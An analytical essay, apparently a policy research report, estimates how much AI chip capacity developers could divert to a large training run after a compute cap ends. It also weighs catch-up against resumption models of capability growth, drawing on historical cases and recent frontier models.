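| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method. For OpenAI, Epoch AI works out how many chips the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity could run, assuming that its mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales over the period. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, so the OpenAI figure is fairly solid. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on an internal OpenAI memo about its competitor.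 For Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimates the parent company's fleet and then makes an informed guess at the lab's share, between a third and two thirds for Google and between a third and four fifths for Meta. The ranges come from running each calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Google can change how it divides its chips among uses, so the guess about that division matters less here. It had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, or 21% of the fleet, and could take chips from search and advertising if it wanted a very large run badly enough. About half of its AI compute served its cloud business, and chips used by outside customers would be harder to take back.

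The leading labs are also increasing their share. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI expected in May, it will finish the year with about 7 million H100e, or 17% of the fleet.

### The cost of withdrawing chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute, roughly 900,000 H100e, for research and training. That was enough for a training run five times the size of Grok 4's without cutting off any customers, but OpenAI would have had to suspend its experiments and smaller training runs for 100 days.

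A larger run means giving up sales. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, and it was expected to spend about $6 billion on compute that quarter. If it had moved all its inference chips to training for 100 days, it would have lost about $12 billion in revenue, nearly twice the cost of all its compute over the same period. Many customers would have gone to competitors, and some would probably have stayed with them.

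Developers can avoid part of this cost by borrowing chips when customers need them least. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated a day-night cycle in which up to four times the usual number of chips was available for part of the run. With total computation held constant, their method shortened training by 38% without reducing quality. The extra chips shortened conventional training by only 20%, because it lost time whenever chips joined. The model had just 2 billion parameters, but the idea doesn't seem specific to small models.

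A developer with enough money can also rent from a competitor. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. But few sites of that size are likely to be available, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts. A tenant with a long contract can more easily move its chips to a different use, since it is paying for them anyway, but the contract also makes it harder for other developers to rent those chips.

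Cloud contracts are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they restrict what a tenant does with the chips. One fairly clear limit applies to the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud services. Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no right to move these chips to research. They made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

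### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The limits described so far matter less for reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts are generated by ordinary inference. Calculating an update takes about twice as much arithmetic per token as running the model forwards, but generating the attempts takes more chip time because memory bandwidth limits its speed. The chips generating attempts can use a version of the model from a few updates ago, so they don't have to stay synchronized with the training cluster. They receive new parameters occasionally and send back text.

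The largest reinforcement-learning run over the internet so far, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 groups of chips to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Its inference network used four times as much compute as its training nodes, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, only a fifth of the compute has to be in a tightly connected cluster. With Colossus 2 as that cluster, a run could use 7.4 million H100e, or 18% of the fleet, of which 5.9 million would be in ordinary inference data centres. The run would use fewer FLOP than the formula gives for that many chips, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory. Inference-only chips and remote sites, which are poorly suited to pretraining, would work well for the inference.

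Generating synthetic data is even easier to spread out, since a developer can produce text on any chip at any time and store it until it is needed. Epoch AI expects that a very large run would spend much of its compute on these two kinds of work. Cloud companies are preparing for this mix of work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that can reallocate chips between pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If a cap does not count the compute used to generate text, a developer can generate synthetic data while the cap is still in force.

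### How long a run can last

All these totals assume a 100-day run, and a longer run gives proportionally more FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, and that the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months. Beyond that, a developer would do better to start later, with better methods and chips.

Suppose a training run must finish by a fixed date, and better algorithms and chips raise the value of an hour of training at a continuous rate g. A longer run gets more hours but must start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. Its value is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), where T is its length, and is largest when T = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range, which allows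 for uncertainty in both rates, is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training for 8.6 months instead of 100 days multiplies the run's total compute by 2.6, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. The best run length after a cap could be longer or shorter. If the cap had slowed algorithmic progress, developers would gain less by waiting to start, so longer runs would make sense. But a developer that feared a competitor or a new restriction would want to finish sooner.

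### Three cases

The first case is Colossus 2 alone. The second is the whole fleet of one leading developer, between the 11% of the world's chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and the 17% it may have reached since. The third is a US national programme that takes half of the five big owners' chips, or about 35% of the world's total, and leaves the rest for essential services and existing customers.

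| Case | Convertible share | Run in 100 days, end of 2026 | Time to mobilise | Size relative to the cap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 3.5% | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Weeks | About 20 times |
| One developer's whole fleet | 11% to 17% | 1.4 to 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 to 6 months | 110 to 540 times |
| A US national programme | 35% | 4.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 months to 2 years | 350 to 1,100 times |

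The mobilisation times are rough judgements. At a single site, the chips and network are already in place, so the owner mainly has to move other work elsewhere, including Anthropic's at Colossus 2. A developer with many sites has to wind down services, adapt its software and perhaps improve the links between sites. A government would first need legal powers over several companies' chips, and would then have to combine hardware not designed to work together. The totals for the second and third cases do not subtract the loss from training across sites, which could be as much as half.

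China would have less computing power to draw on. In a dataset covering 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, Pilz and colleagues found that China had 15% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and the United States had 75%. If those proportions still hold and a Chinese programme took half the country's chips, it would have 7% or 8% of the world total, less than one leading US developer has.

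The last column applies these shares to the five-year example, except for the single site, which is limited by electricity. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several sites once a cluster needs more than 10 gigawatts. If computing power per watt keeps improving by 34% a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues measured, a 10-gigawatt site could hold about 35 million H100e at the end of 2030. Even at the lower of its two recent growth rates, the whole fleet would then need about 450 gigawatts, which is close to the average electricity demand of the United States, so five more years of such growth looks like an upper limit. If the fleet grew half as fast, one developer could do a run 11 to 30 times the size of the cap, and the national programme could do one 35 to 60 times the size of the cap.

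Returning to the uncapped trend would require a training run about 300 times the cap. No single site could carry out a run that large. One developer could complete it in 100 days only if the fleet had grown at close to its recent rate and the developer gave up nearly all its other work. If the developer used only the half of its chips that already do research and training, it would reach 55 to 270 times the cap, or about two orders of magnitude above it.

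## How far a larger training run would raise capability

The capability gain from training a model with 55 to 270 times the permitted compute depends on whether developers can skip the years they missed under the cap or have to work through them. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes a simplified model of each possibility and says the truth is somewhere between them.

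### Catching up or resuming

In the catch-up model, the capability developers could reach keeps rising while the cap holds them back. Once the cap is lifted, they quickly reach the level they would have reached without it. In the resumption model, they continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a three-year delay leaves them three years behind permanently. An overhang produces a jump only to the extent that the catch-up model is right.

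The catch-up model assumes that developers can quickly turn money into training compute, and that more compute gives a correspondingly better model. For this to hold, they must already have enough good data for a much larger model, and software that works on far more chips than they have used before. The resumption model assumes that developers acquire data, engineering experience and better methods during each run, so if a run uses far more compute than the last one, most of the extra compute is wasted.

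A model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would surely have been weaker than GPT-4, but nobody knows by how much. Stein-Perlman also expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better for a developer that did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier.

A cap also deprives developers of the benefits of better models, which they can't fully recover on the day it ends. Better models bring in revenue to pay for more compute, attract investors and researchers, and provide user data for training the next models. Stein-Perlman thinks these feedback loops speed up progress on balance, which makes a full catch-up less realistic. The loss would be smaller under a growth cap than under a full pause, since the permitted run in the example still grows tenfold and companies keep selling access to their models.

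### Converting the shortfall into years

Without a cap, training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, so the shortfall of 2.5 OOM equals about 3.6 years of growth. Developers under the cap take five years to reach a run size that they would otherwise have reached in 1.4. A full catch-up would therefore deliver at most about 3.6 years of missed progress at once.

This figure does not depend much on the trend in training compute. With T, c and r as before, the missed years are T × (1 − c/r). Epoch AI's 90% interval for training compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives 3.3 to 3.7 missed years. The supply of chips makes more difference. A developer that used only its research and training chips would recover 2.5 to 3.5 years of compute growth. If the fleet had grown half as fast, even a leading developer using its whole fleet would recover only 1.5 to 2.1 years.

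The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of what this means for capability. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, 3.6 years of progress would add about 50 points, compared with the roughly 30 gained since those models came out.

### Better methods under the cap

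The 3.6-year figure is based on the assumptions that developers missed only compute and that nothing else improved in the meantime. But under a cap on raw FLOP, developers can still look for better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accounts for both hardware and software with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software.

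Software progress appears to be fast, though estimates of its rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives fourfold to eightfold, depending on the reference models. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes better data as well as better algorithms, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

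Suppose software progress adds a OOM a year and continues at the same rate under the cap. Effective compute would then have grown by r + a without the cap and grows by c + a with it. The cap still costs 2.5 OOM, but a normal year now contains more progress, so those 2.5 OOM are worth fewer years:

jump in years = shortfall / (r + a)

The jump is 2.1 years with threefold software progress and 1.5 years with tenfold progress. It is 2.5 years at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 1.0 year at the high end. The model trained after the cap would be equally good relative to an uncapped one in all four cases. Faster software progress makes the jump smaller because developers under the cap would already have come further by other means.

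### Gains that depend on scale

In the formula, software progresses at the same speed whatever the size of the runs, but there is evidence against that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed about 6 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

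Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that the move to transformers had made training 352 times more efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct. If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones, whose benefit grows as runs get larger.

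Under a cap, developers would forgo that part of software progress, then collect it all at once in the first much larger run. The jump would be bigger than the formula gives:

| Software progress without a cap | None depends on scale | Half depends on scale | All depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| Tenfold a year | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |

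In the last column, all progress slows in proportion to the growth of training runs, which gives the original 3.6 years again. This is hard to believe, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, and the study did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved a good deal over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that some advances work at any scale, and cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier on restricted hardware.

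A cap might also prevent researchers from discovering new methods, though here the evidence gives more support to the view that progress would continue. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on eight H100 chips. Among innovations that use a significant amount of compute, requirements have been rising by a factor of 2.5 a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, roughly a thousandth of the permitted run in the example.

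Barnett and Gundlach disagree less than they seem to, because researchers can find a method with much less compute than they need to get most of its benefit. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, by Barnett's estimate, but most of the benefit came years later in runs thousands of times larger. A cap at the present frontier would allow somebody to invent the next transformer, but would make its value harder to recognise.

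Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method, and warns that proving a method works at scale may take far more. Researchers under a cap would also have a reason to choose methods that suit small models, and some of those methods would fail in a larger run.

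Methods that take very large experiments to find would therefore arrive late. They count towards the progress missed under the cap, but the first run after it can't use them because nobody will have found them yet. They would instead make progress faster than usual over the next year or two. Overall, a jump of 1.5 to 3 years of progress seems reasonable if a developer makes up the whole shortfall and the run goes well.

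### A model of compute slowdowns

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the dependence of algorithms on compute into a forecast. They measured capability by *time horizon*, a metric from the research group METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

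Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI was about 0.95, which means algorithms improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows.

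If all research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon therefore grows half as fast too. If the number of human researchers keeps growing as before, progress slows by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that an agent able to do a month's work with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that the delay would be seven years at 80% reliability. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. Models have improved faster since the paper came out, so the dates are probably too late, but the relevant result here is how strongly progress depends on compute.

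A training cap would slow progress less than an equal slowdown in all compute, because it leaves experiments alone. If all research compute grew at the cap's 0.2 OOM a year, the model's rate of progress would fall to 29% of normal. If only the largest runs did, while experiment compute kept growing by 0.7 OOM a year, it would be:

(0.2 + 0.95 × 0.7) / (0.7 + 0.95 × 0.7) ≈ 63% of normal

Five years at that rate is worth 3.2 normal years, so developers would miss about 1.8, close to the lower half of the table.

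The paper does not consider what happens when compute returns, but the answer follows from its equations. The time horizon depends only on the present amounts of A and C, so skipping the sizes in between does not reduce it. If C rises by 2.5 OOM, the horizon rises as soon as the new model is ready. In data on two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, ten times more training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times longer. An increase of 2.5 OOM would make it about 14 times longer. That is 26 months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time, or less than a year at the three-month doubling time that the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* reports for models since 2024.

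If the cap had also limited compute for experiments, algorithms would catch up after it ended, producing a second wave of progress following the one from larger training runs. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms adjust to a change in compute with a half-life of months when compute is growing quickly.

The forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a different model, in which a better method raises the value of later FLOP but cannot improve an AI model that has already been trained. A tenfold cut in research compute makes progress about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Applying its equations to a sudden increase in compute instead gives a burst of very fast progress that fades as the new training adds up. Both models therefore suggest catch-up, largely because neither includes the experience gained from earlier runs.

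The Whitfill estimate also assumes constant returns to compute, but the data show some levelling off among the largest models. If each further tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, a cap delays hard milestones for longer, but the jump when it ends is smaller than 14-fold. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more compute.

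### Data and experience at a new scale

Under the usual rule, developers increase the number of parameters and the amount of data equally, so each grows with the square root of compute. A run 300 times larger would therefore need about 18 times more data, which is still a great deal of text to find or generate. One of the engineers behind GPT-4.5 said OpenAI was already "much more data bound" in some respects (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT-4.5*).

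Developers can still improve their training data during a cap. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment comparing old and new model designs with old and new training data. On a simple reading of the results, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from finding and filtering better data. Very little of that work requires a record-breaking training run. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the more extreme case of AI systems automating research, and concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

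Engineering experience is harder to build up in advance. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI was aiming at a tenfold increase over GPT-4. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team could not have used exactly the same software as before and had to train across several clusters because no single one was large enough. The run began so badly that it was expected to finish in about two years, and engineers sped it up while it was in progress. In the five-year example, returning to trend would mean taking two and a half tenfold steps at once.

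GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, it did worse than o3-mini, which cost a fiftieth as much. Transformer similarly reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Comparisons between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini mix up scale with methods, because only o3-mini had the new reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI probably could not have applied it to a model the size of GPT-4.5 in time, since that would have taken more experiments and training tasks than it had. So it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though it had more chips than before.

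Compute looks more powerful across a larger number of models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released up to March 2025. Among the best ones, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, by 0.79. At that rate, 2.5 OOM more compute would take a model from 50% to about 88%. The data mostly predate reasoning models, and the developers had reached each size in steps, so the study doesn't show what happens when a developer skips two steps. Still, the results make the pure resumption model, in which the extra compute is nearly worthless, look unlikely.

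### How soon a much larger run could succeed

Companies spend most of their research compute on finding out what to do before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out the final runs' share of research compute spending at three companies:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
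| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from the documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train each released model, the speed of the chips and the price of renting them. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training cost is a guess at the cost of a single video model.

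If a developer uses all its research chips for a 100-day final run, these shares imply that the full programme would take from 1.2 years at MiniMax's share to 2.9 years at OpenAI's. The developer could do much of that work before the cap ended, in runs up to the legal limit. Some of the spending also went on unreleased models and on synthetic data, which a developer can store.

Only testing at sizes between the old limit and the new run has to wait until the cap ends. OpenAI did several "very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5. Companies behind the frontier can usually do less of this testing by learning from the leaders, which may be why MiniMax's share was higher, although Z.ai's was not much above OpenAI's. After a cap, there would be no leader to learn from unless somebody had broken it.

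A developer in a hurry could skip the tests and start the full run as soon as it had assembled the chips, two to six months after repeal. With 100 days of training and some post-training, it might have a model within a year, but with a considerable risk of wasting the money. A more careful developer would probably do one or two intermediate runs first and take one to two years. Those runs would also give safety researchers some of the intermediate models they would otherwise miss.

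### Early signs of catch-up

The rate of progress under the cap would give the first evidence of how far a larger training run would raise capability. If better methods work equally well at every scale and improve efficiency tenfold a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index should rise by about 10 points a year under the cap, compared with 14 before. If all progress depends on larger runs, it should rise by only 4. Over five years, the shortfall from the earlier rate would be about 20 points in the first case and 50 in the second. A marked slowdown would therefore be a warning that capability may jump once larger runs are allowed. However, a fall in investment or a shortage of ideas would slow the index in the same way, and ending the cap would not fix either.

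Developers could also test directly, without exceeding the limit, whether they can skip intermediate sizes. They would take methods that researchers had developed in runs a hundredth of the permitted size and use them in runs at the limit. If the resulting models performed as predicted from the smaller runs, skipping sizes would look feasible. Frequent failures would favour resumption. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because the test covers only two of the 2.5 orders of magnitude, all at scales that engineers already know.

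Once the cap ended, the size of the first runs would also help distinguish catch-up from resumption, because a developer that expected to catch up would have little reason to begin with a run only three times larger. The results would be the clearest sign. Under catch-up, the index would rise by 20 points or more on top of the usual 14 a year, then continue at roughly its old rate from the higher level. Under resumption, it would return to 14 points a year without making up the growth lost during the cap.

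One exceptional model would not be enough to show how far a larger training run would raise capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points above the company's previous best on its own version of the index, making half a year's progress in two months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity benchmarks. Anthropic credited human research and kept the details secret, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected that the cause was a larger or better pretraining run of perhaps 10²⁷ FLOP. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

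Outsiders could not settle that argument because they didn't know how much compute Anthropic had used. A regulator enforcing a training cap would know this figure for every large run and could compare it with the results from several developers over the first year or two.

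## What past restrictions and idle capacity show

If AI developers can catch up quickly once a restriction ends, people working on other technologies should sometimes have done the same. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for cases in which something outside a technology, such as a law or a war, halted its progress while an important input kept improving, and the technology then progressed fast enough to return to its old trend. The input might be the engine in a racing car, or the chips in the case of AI.

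### A search across other technologies

Heninger used AI Impacts' 21 case studies of possible sudden jumps in technology and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track the cost and output of a product over time. He went through several hundred graphs, looking for a steady trend followed by a pause and a rapid recovery. When he found one, he looked into what had caused the pause. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

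The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car took it. The record climbed very fast over the next two years, though not quite to the old trend line, and then stalled again. This fits the idea of an overhang fairly well, because engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. Heninger added that hardly anybody was spending money on the record. In a more important field, somebody might have used the new technology sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

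Other graphs showed the pattern expected from an overhang, but for technical reasons rather than because of a restriction. Optical fibre capacity paused because the next generation of cables needed three separate improvements at once, then returned almost exactly to its trend. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. The bans Heninger considered included Prohibition in the United States. He found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

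He therefore concluded that technologies do not typically develop an overhang, and he suggested several reasons. Temporary bans tend to be extended or replaced by other rules, as in 1975, when biologists replaced a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and the people are slow to return. The input may also stop improving if its makers lose a major customer.

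Several readers thought the examples supported the opposite conclusion, and one asked why the land speed record did not count. The complaint is partly fair, because most of the several hundred graphs probably show technologies that nobody ever interrupted, and these provide no evidence about what follows an interruption. The success rate should be based only on cases in which an outside force stopped progress while the input kept improving. Heninger did not report how many such cases there were, and he described only a handful of candidates. One partial success among a handful would be a much higher rate than one in several hundred.

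He also gave nuclear power as an example of a technology where people do not expect overhang. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before regulation tightened. Extending that trend to the present would make them about a million times cheaper, but advocates of looser rules hope only for a tenfold fall in building costs. A reader replied that materials alone set a floor on the cost, and that the industry would have to rebuild its workforce and suppliers before it could catch up. If the reader is right, nuclear power had no stockpile to draw on, so it is weak evidence about a cap that leaves the chips in place.

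### Warships after the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, proposed by another reader, is probably the best counterexample. It limited the tonnage of the great powers' navies and nearly stopped the building of battleships. The treaty system lapsed in 1936, after several countries had cheated or found loopholes and Japan had walked out. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. By 1945 it had built 27 more large carriers and 114 escort carriers. If an escort carrier counts as 0.3 of a large one, the new ships amounted to about eight times the pre-war carrier force. During the treaty years, engineers had also improved the aircraft that made carriers so useful.

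Heninger had not considered this case, so he looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The US navy seemed to show a pause and a catch-up, growing from 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The Italian navy possibly did too. None of the other great powers' navies showed this pattern, although the treaties had restricted several of them.

He then consulted Bean, who writes the naval history blog Naval Gazing, and became convinced that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, gave the wrong year for the first nuclear submarine, and in places seemed to be off by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no dataset for the period was accurate even to within a factor of two.

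The figures were probably those that Crisher and Souva describe in *Power at Sea*, since the years match. They say they counted only active warships above a minimum size and armament, which is hard to reconcile with Bean's criticism. They changed their counting rules in 1906 and 1947 but not in between, so a rule change cannot explain the wartime rise. *Power at sea 2.0* (2026) extends the data to 2025 and adds measures of fleet composition, so someone could now repeat the comparison more carefully.

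Even with better data, the war would remain the main problem. Heninger argued that an industrial country's tonnage mostly reflects the international situation and how much it chooses to spend. The United States would have built a great many ships after Pearl Harbor whether or not it had signed a treaty in 1922. Finding the treaty's effect would require comparing the navy of 1945 with the navy the same war would have produced without the treaty. The pattern in the other navies also counts against a general catch-up effect, though only weakly, given the data.

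The naval buildup was also less sudden than it looks. Tonnage rose from 2.0 to 11.3 million tons in five years, or about 42% a year, and that growth required wartime spending. Shipyards had to build nearly all of those ships after the treaties lapsed, whereas under a training cap the chips would already be installed.

### Graphics chips and the ChatGPT boom

AI may have had an overhang of its own before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Steve Newman writes in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay for Second Thoughts, that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that chip factories could switch easily to new designs. There was also a vast amount of digital text to train on, and most office work had already moved to computers. According to Newman, the world's AI computing capacity has since grown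 a thousandfold.

That last figure looks too high. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly 190-fold by the time of Newman's essay. Either way the growth was enormous, but it is less clear that it came from a stockpile. A gaming graphics card does the right kind of arithmetic, but it has no fast link to thousands of others. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips, according to leaked data cited by Transformer. As ChatGPT took off, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, Epoch AI reports. Companies mostly bought new chips, and the idle capacity was in the factories, which could make AI chips in place of other products.

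Idle factory capacity takes longer to put to use than a stock of finished chips. The expansion has lasted four years so far, and the size of the largest training runs did not obviously jump when it began. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute covers the years before and after the expansion began.

After ChatGPT showed investors how many people wanted the product, developers bought graphics chips as fast as manufacturers could deliver them. Developers already knew how to use more, and nobody had restricted the use of these chips for AI.

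The same surplus will not be available again. Newman cites a forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027, which would leave much less to divert from phones and laptops. After a long cap, developers would depend on the AI chips already in data centres, which they could put to use within months.

### The break in pretraining growth

A more recent case more closely resembles a cap, because the largest training runs fell behind while the chip fleet kept growing. Each full generation of GPT models had used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, but the model OpenAI released in August 2025 used a smaller training run than GPT-4.5. Other companies had slowed down too. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used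 less than three times its compute.

Labs paused the growth of their training compute without any law requiring it, because reasoning training was more worthwhile and chips were scarcer within a single lab than worldwide. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have occupied around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. It thought that growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance" because data centres were still being built.

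The next large run that OpenAI has described was GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. It was the company's biggest training project to date and its first pretraining run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Lü (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI has not published the FLOP, so any estimate is rough. The chips at its Texas site perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming 100,000 of them, 35% utilisation and 100 days, the run would have used about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.5 times as much as Grok 4. Twice the chips or twice the time would make it three times Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have given more than six times by then, so OpenAI seems to have resumed growth without catching up with that trend.

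GPT-6 Astra's results depend a good deal on who chose the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). But in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 61 on a broad index of intelligence, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On an index for coding agents, it beat Sol by two points while using a third of the tokens.

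Astra's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index fall between these accounts. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Epoch AI has since put Astra at 169. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a lead of four to seven points over Sol equals three to six months of progress, which is a good gain for a new model but not a jump of several years.

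Even this gain did not come from scale alone. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning that some of its layers process the same text more than once, and OpenAI also credits advances in reinforcement learning. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Epoch AI says is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but "just one data point". The record had risen about ten points in ten weeks, compared with a normal rise of fewer than three. Progress may have sped up in autumn 2026, but as with Mythos Preview, outsiders cannot tell whether a larger training run was the cause.

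Reasoning training had also kept the index rising quickly while the best models used little more training compute than GPT-4, so there was less to catch up on than the size of the runs suggests.

The one deliberate halt in this period was too short to provide useful evidence about hardware overhang. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of an advanced model in August 2026 over security and alignment concerns. Yicai reported that the pause lasted two weeks. At its latest growth rate, the world's fleet of AI hardware grows by less than 4% in that time.

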